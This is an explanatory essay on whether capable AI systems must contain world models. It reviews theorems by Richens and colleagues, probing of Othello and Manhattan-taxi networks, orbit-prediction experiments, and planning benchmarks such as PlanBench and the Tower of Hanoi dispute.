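Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable system needs a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from repeatedly sensing and acting without any internal representation. People often cited a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby against this view, as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But the "model" in that theorem can be trivial, since, as Richens and colleagues note, a controller that takes the same action in every state could qualify.

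Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve some outcome, such as a person, a company or a program.

The two lights from earlier illustrate the method. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether Y will be on. It cannot see either light, but an experimenter tells it in advance that she will switch Y off with probability *q* and otherwise force X on.

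If X causes Y, then Y will be on with probability (1 − *q*) × 0.9. A good agent guesses "on" until *q* passes 4/9, when this probability falls below 0.5, and then switches to "off". If Y causes X, forcing X on has no effect on Y, which will be on with probability (1 − *q*) × 0.5. The agent should then guess "off" as soon as *q* is above zero.

So someone who gradually raises *q* and sees only the agent's guesses can tell which way the causation runs and calculate how strong it is. The change at *q* = 4/9 means that forcing X on makes Y come on with probability 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

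The general proof applies this idea to a whole network of variables. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition. To control an outcome reliably, an agent has to know how the outcome's direct causes affect it. When someone tampers with the causes of those causes, the agent has to know about these earlier causes too, and so on through everything upstream.

Richens and Everitt showed how to recover, for a perfect agent, all the causal relations and probabilities among the variables that influence the agent's score, including variables it never observes. As in the hierarchy theorem, there are exceptions of zero volume. They measured an imperfect agent by its regret, which is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible score. When the regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be missing.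 They tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables.

They also showed the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. In their setting, adapting well is therefore equivalent to having the causal information.

Their everyday example is a doctor who assesses patients' risks and then moves to a ward where everyone has received a particular treatment. She can't experiment on these patients by making random decisions, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system that did equally well would need the same knowledge.

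### What the 2024 theorem requires

This applies only to an agent that does well under every mixture of a large class of changes to every relevant variable, which no human doctor could manage. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer changes has learned part of the causal model. That seems plausible, but it also means that an agent's success in a few new settings doesn't establish much about its causal model.

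The agent must also make good decisions immediately, without retraining, when it knows what has changed. This is reasonable to ask of the doctor, but a robot that performs poorly in a new building for an hour and then does well has not met the condition. It may have known little beforehand and learned what it needed during that hour. Many definitions of AGI also value quick learning, so leaving it out is a considerable gap.

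In the original version, the agent's decisions also could not affect the environment that determined its score, so it could diagnose a patient, for example, but not treat one. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and covers cases such as a robot that moves around an industrial plant, uses tools and transforms products.

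The recovered model also describes only the effects of interventions. It can distinguish the two ways of wiring the lights, but not the two explanations of the drug trial, because every intervention in the trial has the same result under both. An agent could make perfect decisions in every version of that trial without knowing whether the untreated patient would have recovered. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee understanding "like we do" if that includes knowing why something happened.

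### How pursuing many goals can reveal a predictive model

The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. It examines whether an agent could follow many different instructions in one environment without learning how that environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can choose from at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed transition probability P. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model, in this paper, is a sufficiently accurate estimate of all these probabilities.

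A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen at some point, and then immediately turn on the dishwasher". The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. Goals can also include alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent does not have to succeed every time, since even the best possible agent will sometimes be unlucky. It has to succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, on every goal up to depth *n*. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must do at least 90% as well. For any such agent that doesn't choose at random, the authors proved that someone who knows only its choices can estimate each transition probability with an error of at most

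√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an action works half the time (P = 0.5) and the agent handles goals of depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. If δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to do only a tenth as well as the best one, the bound rises to 0.22. But if this weaker agent can handle goals of depth 10,001, the bound falls to 0.02. An agent that handles long sequences of steps must therefore contain accurate information, even if it fails on most of them.

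The bound is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.001, it still allows an error of nearly 0.005 for the agent with δ = 0.1 and depth 101, about five times the probability itself. The agent might not have learned to distinguish a rare accident from an impossible one.

The recovery procedure works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a certain button opens a door 30% of the time, and that a researcher wants to learn this figure from a robot. She gives it a goal with two alternatives:

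1. Step left, then press the button 20 times in all, with the door opening at most *k* times.
2. Step right, then press the button 20 times in all, with the door opening more than *k* times.

The researcher only needs to see the robot's first step. If *k* is 5, the door will open more than five times with probability 0.58, so a good robot steps right. If *k* is 6, the door will open at most six times with probability 0.61, so it steps left. The robot switches at *k* = 6, so the procedure's estimate is (6 − ½) / 20 = 0.275. With 200 presses, it would switch at *k* = 60, giving an estimate of 0.2975. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

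The paper also proves that an agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to get it what it wants, but not how likely. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be equally good, and the agent's choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

### The experiments

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then tried to recover the transition probabilities using a simplified version of the procedure.

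With 500 steps of training, the average error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 as the depth of the goals rose from 10 to 600. With 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031, and nearly all of that improvement had come by a depth of 100. An agent with little training had a poor model of its environment, so giving it deeper goals didn't reduce the error much.

None of the agents met the theorem's main condition, because each failed completely on some goals. The recovered models were still fairly accurate as long as the agents did well on average. This matters for applying the theorem to real AI systems, whose abilities are so uneven that they will hardly ever meet a guarantee covering every goal.

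An average error of 0.031 is not negligible, however, because the probabilities of the 20 possible next states must add up to 1 and so average 0.05. The agents were also model-based, meaning the researchers had built them to learn transition probabilities and plan with them. The experiment was a fair test of the recovery method, since the procedure used only the agents' choices, but it did not test whether an agent without a built-in model would develop one. The paper relies on the proof for that claim.

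### Extensions and objections from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. For the theorem to apply to an agent that chooses at random, the agent has to do more than half as well as the best one. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, and no one could infer a world model from its choices.

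Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the robot at the door might have to choose between getting the door to open on one press and seeing it stay shut on several presses in a row. The door opens with probability 0.3 and stays shut three times running with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so the robot should prefer three failures to one success. But 0.7⁴ is only 0.240, so it should prefer one success to four failures. From those two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

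The same paper contains the most useful criticism of the result. When the agent can't see everything, an optimal strategy for the goals in the proof is to make the right first move and then act at random. There is no deadline, so the agent will eventually reach the right state and try the right action. It only has to work out which of the two alternatives is more likely. Cifuentes suggests that the result might no longer hold if the agent were penalized for taking longer.

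This weakens the connection with planning. A person who books flights, packs and gets to the airport on time has to put her actions in a sensible order, whereas the agent in this proof only has to judge odds correctly. It may even achieve a goal without realising it, because the goals refer to hidden states. If they referred only to what the agent could observe, an agent in a completely unobservable environment could be optimal while knowing nothing about that environment.

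Competence at a single task reveals far less about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from seeing a non-random policy, or rule for choosing actions, that is optimal for one reward. If the observer starts out considering all possible environments equally likely, they learn exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits for *n* states and *m* actions. This is the amount needed to pick one of *m* actions in each of *n* states.

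For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, which is very little, since a complete description of the environment requires 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 separate probabilities. The result applies to almost any reward, including ones that require long sequences of actions. An agent can therefore be perfect at one long task while its choices reveal hardly anything about the world. The 2025 theorem depends on the variety of goals.

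### What a recovered model leaves out

A predictive model of this kind need not be a full causal model. Richens and colleagues show this with an environment in which each state consists of two variables, X and Y. The transition probabilities give the likelihood of each combination of values after each action, but they generally don't determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X at that moment, just as watching the two lights didn't.

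The agent has some causal knowledge because it can predict the effects of its own actions. If one of those actions switched X on directly, the transition probabilities would include the effect on Y. But if it has no such action, it can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which variable causes the other. This knowledge would matter only if someone else intervened to change X. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

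If a system satisfied the conditions of both theorems, a definition based on its behaviour would guarantee some of what people want from a definition based on internals, so the choice between the two definitions would matter less. But nobody can check a system's success rate on every goal in an environment as large and changeable as the real world. Even if a system passed such a check, the theorems would guarantee only that it contains the *information* in a world model, which is less than most people mean by understanding.

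Block's lookup machine illustrates the difference. The environment in the experiments has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If the recovery procedure uses 100 values of *k* for each combination, a table with 200,000 entries could list the right first move for every goal the procedure needs. A researcher could then recover an accurate world model from a system that only looks up moves in this table and follows a simple routine for reaching a given state and trying a given action. The table contains the information because whoever filled it in knew the probabilities.

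Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table could not cover them all. An agent that succeeded at all of them would need a more compact way of choosing what to do, much as a language model needs one to hold a conversation. The agent might store the transition probabilities and plan with them, or use rules that happen to produce the same choices. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't establish that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

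An agent with an excellent model of its environment might still fail because it plans badly. The recovery procedure could then underestimate what the agent knows, but researchers might find the knowledge the procedure missed by examining the agent's activations.

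## Whether trained networks contain world models

A network's activations are long lists of numbers without labels. Researchers have two basic ways to find out what the numbers represent. One is to train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a given fact from the activations. The other is to change the activations and check whether the network's output changes as it should if the activations represent that fact.

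Both methods became widely known through a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, with the same basic design as OpenAI's GPT models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or any information about the board, and was trained to predict the next square.

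The network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with a particular one of the four opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board off the activations

The Othello network processes each move in eight layers, and each layer produces 512 numbers. A probe uses the numbers from one layer to predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. Li and colleagues trained probes on some positions and tested them on others.

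The simplest probes are linear, meaning they only compute weighted sums of the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while a slightly larger, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of nonlinear probe got about 26% wrong on a network with random weights, so the low error rate depended on what the trained network had learned.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether discs were black or white. The network instead records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

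The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. Black moves on odd turns, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. This is an xor of two facts, like the one in the drug trial, and a weighted sum of the two can't compute it.

### Changing the board

A probe may find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore stopped the network partway through its calculation and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They then let the network finish and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

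Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The network can't have memorised the right moves for boards that no legal game could produce, yet the method worked just as well on 1,000 of them, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector representing "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Errors fell to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

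These experiments are good evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The "causal" finding is that changing the representation changes the network's output. This doesn't establish whether the network has a causal model of the game. Richens and colleagues cite the Othello result as an example of a network representing only the environment's state, which they don't count as a world model.

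Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that the network represents more than the current board. They could read off which discs the latest move had flipped, and reversing that information changed the network's predictions roughly as expected. A system that represents both the current board and the effect of the latest move has at least part of what it needs to predict how the game will change.

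### One model or many local rules

A person following an Othello game from a list of moves would update the board after each one, using the same rule for flipping discs everywhere on the board. The network can't work this way because a game has up to 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers and can't run its results through them again.

Researchers who traced the network's calculations in 2024 concluded that it probably uses many local rules instead. According to one rule, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The network applies this rule only to those squares. The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 already belongs to the player, and other rules in later layers then correct the mistake.

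The same researchers listed 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. For about three quarters of these arrangements, they found a single unit in the network that detected the arrangement almost perfectly. The unit usually also detected other arrangements that allow the same move. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact method.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it needs less information by then, because few squares are empty and a larger share of those are legal moves. But changing the network's internal representation of the board in the second half of a game still changed its predictions correctly, so the network was still using that representation.

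The two readings are compatible, because a collection of local rules can produce an accurate board. The difference matters for a definition of AGI because people disagree about what understanding requires. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the network tracks the state of its small world but seems to lack the compact principle that a person would use to do so.

### A street map of Manhattan

A network that relies on many local rules may predict correctly in ordinary cases even if its predictions do not together describe one consistent world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests for this consistency in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

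They first show why checking one prediction at a time is a weak test. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is rarely full.

Their main experiment used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They converted each trip into a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained networks to predict the next direction. The directions followed either the shortest route, the shortest route after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, or a random walk. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

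The coherence tests compare the continuations a network accepts after different starts to a trip. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both, which Vafa and colleagues call "compression". If the routes lead to different intersections, the network should recognise continuations that are possible from one but not the other, which they call "distinction".

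| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with "traffic" | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top prediction is a legal turn | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, share of real differences found | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
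| Valid trips, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The probe results were excellent even for the two shortest-route networks, which did badly on compression, distinction and detours. A network can therefore represent the current location without a usable map of the area around it.

In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a valid route to the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. Trips in the shortest-route training data averaged about 38 turns, and about 32% of trips that long would include at least one detour (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32). The network failed on 31% of trips, so a single detour apparently made it fail on most of the trips that had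 one.

The compression score needs more careful interpretation because the test is very strict. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after the first route. The pair failed if the network gave any turn in any of them a probability below 1% after the second route. Each continuation had 30 turns, so a pair had to pass 900 comparisons. If disagreements were independent, one in every 1,300 turns would lower the score to about 0.5. This helps explain how the random-walk network could get a mediocre score and still handle nearly all detours.

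Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They placed the real intersections on a map and added nonexistent streets only when a route required them. The random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Random mistakes would not have had this effect, because when the researchers added mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

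The same tests help settle whether the Othello network's local rules form a coherent board. The rules do so in the network trained on random games, which scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction. At least 96% of its games remained legal however often the researchers replaced its moves. A second network from Li and colleagues, trained on championship games, scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction. At most 5% of its games were legal when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced.

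Vafa and colleagues conclude that a network learns more about the structure of its world from random data. This makes sense, since expert players avoid most of the possible positions and a driver on the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn. But the championship network was trained on only about 110,000 games, while the network trained on random games had 20 million, so the quantity of data could explain much of the difference. The taxi experiment is a somewhat better comparison. The "traffic" network had many more weights than the shortest-route network and was trained on ten times as many trips, yet it handled detours no better, so variety seems to matter as well as quantity.

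### From planetary orbits to forces

A world model is also desirable because it should help with new tasks. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' orbits very accurately, but Newton's law of gravity also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

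A network with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Its R², the share of the variation that its predictions captured, was above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1.

They then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further on a new task. They gave it the true gravitational force on the planets of our solar system at 1% of the points and had it predict the rest. A network that had learned to work with forces should have needed very few examples, but its predictions were poor.

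In a larger version with about 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for a short formula that described the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

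The comparison in the larger test is not quite fair to the network, because the simple program was given the planet's mass. A planet's orbit reveals a lot about the mass of its sun but almost nothing about the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the network two of the true forces in every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and still got a wrong formula. The test on our solar system avoids the problem because they rescaled the forces for each planet.

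They interpret the five formulas as evidence that the network uses a different law for each sample. This goes too far, because when no short formula fits a set of answers well, a search may return a different poorly fitting one each time, even if the network always works the same way. The finding that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law is firmer.

The paper's results for Othello are more mixed. A network already trained to predict moves was much better at new questions about the board than one that started from scratch. After the same additional training, it identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, against 75% for the other network. But when the researchers gave each board an arbitrary label and taught the networks a few of these labels, prior training did not make the network more consistent about giving identical boards the same label. It tended to treat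 boards with the same legal moves as alike, which is a sensible shortcut for a network previously trained only to predict legal moves.

### Kepler's method or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of avoidable design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval a random starting representation, so the representations of neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only an imprecise map of space, and it could hardly work out gravity without accurate distances.

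Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make the predictions more stable. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, probes could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but were less accurate for the force (about 0.9). With two positions, probes were more accurate for the force (about 0.999) than for the ellipse. They call the networks given 100 positions Keplerian and those given two Newtonian.

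It is less surprising that the second network represents the force than this description suggests. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)².

In this simulation the force equals the acceleration, so a network that sees two positions and correctly predicts the third has already computed nearly everything needed to find the force. Probing also can't show whether either network would do better at the original test, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning.

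Still, their result makes it harder to say that the first network has no world model. An ellipse correctly describes an undisturbed orbit, and the Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions because they were less sensitive to noise. The difference would show if, for example, a passing star changed the planet's velocity. A method that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would predict wrongly until the positions from before the change dropped out, while one that uses the last two positions could predict correctly again almost at once. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn the mechanism will do better in unfamiliar situations.

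### From small networks to language models

The small experiments show that two outcomes are possible in networks of any size. Training a network to predict the next item in a sequence can give it an internal model that controls its output, as in the Othello experiment. It can also produce almost perfect predictions without a coherent map, as in the Manhattan experiment. So we can't determine from accurate predictions alone whether a language model has a world model.

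It is much harder to infer how often each outcome occurs in large language models. Their training text is far more varied than a set of shortest routes but, unlike random games, it doesn't cover all situations evenly. They also go through further training after learning to predict text.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, the models produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3% to 6%. Models already trained on ordinary language usually learned the game more slowly.

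Yuan and Søgaard also found that simple transformations could match one model's activations closely to another's. They regard this as stronger evidence that the models learn the layout of the board than the original probes provided. But they compared the last layer, which the model uses directly to choose a move. Models that predict the same legal moves would probably have similar activations there even if they computed those moves differently. The experiment does make it unlikely that the original result depended on one small network design, but it provides little evidence about what a language model learns about the world from ordinary text.

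Vafa and colleagues (2024) also tested eight language models on a tiny world described in words. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" rule out some of the six possible arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements left only one arrangement. The researchers then gave it two different sets of statements with the same implications and asked whether a further statement was possible. In 79% of cases, GPT-4 gave conflicting answers to at least one of up to five such questions. Being inconsistent on about a quarter of the individual questions would be enough to produce that failure rate. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, failed in 47% of cases. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

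Causal knowledge is also difficult to test because the answers may appear in a language model's training text. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues suggested that language models might be "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from that text without being able to reason about causes. A model that says aspirin relieves headaches is correct about the effect of an intervention, but it may only be repeating a familiar sentence. A test of causal reasoning therefore has to require the model to use a causal law in a case where reciting it is not enough.

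A small experiment in the 2025 orbit paper comes close to this. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun. For ten of these positions they included the size of the gravitational force, labelled only as an "outcome", and asked the models to fill in the rest. They repeated this for five solar systems.

Anyone who realised that the outcomes were forces could have solved the problem with Newton's law of gravitation. The masses stay the same during an orbit, so the force changes only with distance. In one example, the planet moves from about 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the force should rise by a factor of (27.0 / 25.6)² ≈ 1.11. All three models could have reproduced the law if prompted, but most of their predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fit those predictions were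 not Newton's.

This fits the idea of a causal parrot, but there are other possible explanations. The models had to produce hundreds of numbers in one answer and may have made arithmetic errors. They may also have failed to guess that the outcomes were forces. The models and the test are from 2025, so the result may not hold for the systems of late 2026. Researchers could learn more by telling the models in half of the trials that the numbers are forces. If the models succeeded when told this, they would have a usable version of Newton's law but trouble recognising when it applies.

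## What counts as reasoning and planning

Reasoning means using what one knows to reach a new conclusion through intermediate steps, and planning is reasoning about what to do. A system can have a good model of its environment and still choose its actions without using that model. Researchers usually can't tell from a finished plan how the system produced it, so they have to find out another way.

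### Three ways to get the same plan

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. C is on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and a player may move only one block at a time. The shortest solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

A system might recall this solution, since the puzzle is a standard example in AI textbooks. It might follow a rule of thumb such as "unstack everything onto the table, then build the tower from the bottom", which gives the same three moves. Or it might search, using a model of the blocks to predict the arrangement each move leads to, until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so the search would be short.

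The methods give different results once someone changes the puzzle:

| Change | Recalled plan | "Unstack everything first" | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the names of the blocks and moves with nonsense | Fails unless the system recognises the puzzle | Works if the system can still tell which move unstacks a block | Works |
| Start with the goal tower already built and a fourth block, D, on top, and ask for the shortest way to get D onto the table | Illegal first move | 5 moves | 1 move |
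| Start as in the original puzzle but with D on the table too, and allow only three stacks | Illegal first move | Illegal first move | Puts C on D, then continues as before |
| Leave D out and allow only two stacks | Illegal first move | Illegal first move | Finds that there is no solution |

In the last case, a search would show that the player can reach only four arrangements, including the starting one, and that none of them is the goal.

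A cleverer set of rules could pass all of these tests. For example, the rule "leave a block alone if it is already in the right place" handles the second change. But a system that relies on rules needs a new one for each complication, whereas a system that searches only has to update its model of which moves are possible. Passing the tests is therefore stronger evidence of search when the changes are more varied and harder to foresee.

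### Disguised puzzles

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built a benchmark around puzzles like this one. In *PlanBench* (2022) they found the language models of the time "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". They also disguised the puzzles by replacing the names of objects and moves with either misleading words or random strings. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 solved none of 600 puzzles with misleading words and one with random strings. A later version, InstructGPT, solved seven with misleading words and five with random strings.

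Newer models improved on the plain puzzles but hardly at all on the disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain puzzles, while none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised puzzles when the prompt explained how to translate them back. Most of these models' apparent planning ability depended on familiar wording, as one would expect if they were recalling solutions.

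OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% of those in the original disguise and 37.3% of those disguised with new random strings. It solved only 23.6% of larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 plain puzzles with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all the standard puzzles in about a quarter of a second each.

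These results are now outdated. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. These winners are classical planners, programs that take a formal description of the possible actions and search for a sequence that reaches the goal. The researchers generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The language models could not use tools, and the planners had 30 minutes per task.

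| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the random names, identifying Sokoban, for instance, from the structure of the rules. This doesn't seem to have helped much. With random names, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four, the kinds it recognised and the kinds it never did.

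Recall of familiar wording therefore can't explain these results, but rules of thumb might explain some of them. In the block puzzles, the model often unstacked everything onto the table and then built the goal. The test accepted any valid plan, however long, so the extra moves didn't count against it. The language models did especially well on tasks with repetitive action patterns. They did worse than the best planners on Sokoban, where a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the *shortest* plan, and that they use far less computing power.

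### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of discs of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

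To move *n* discs, the player first moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then

M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three discs need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle. A simulator checked every move, and a single mistake meant the attempt failed. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed almost completely on the hardest ones. For the Tower of Hanoi, the failures began at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.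 Putting the complete solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

The paper concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". Gary Marcus took the finding as support for his own criticisms and Kambhampati's in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. The clearest mistake was in the River Crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original researchers had counted these cases as failures. They later dropped these cases but pointed out that the models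 were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

Lawsen also argued that the models reached the limit on answer length or stopped early to avoid reaching it. One had stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, an answer of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 discs, so the limit can't explain failures at eight discs. Stopping early would produce an incomplete list of moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100.

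Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. This shows that the models had the procedure in some form, but not that they could have worked it out, because the program is a common exercise for beginners.

A better defence is that small error rates compound over long solutions. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish the five-disc puzzle in 73% of attempts (0.99³¹), the eight-disc puzzle in 8%, and the ten-disc puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. But this doesn't fit all of the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, and it sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with ten.

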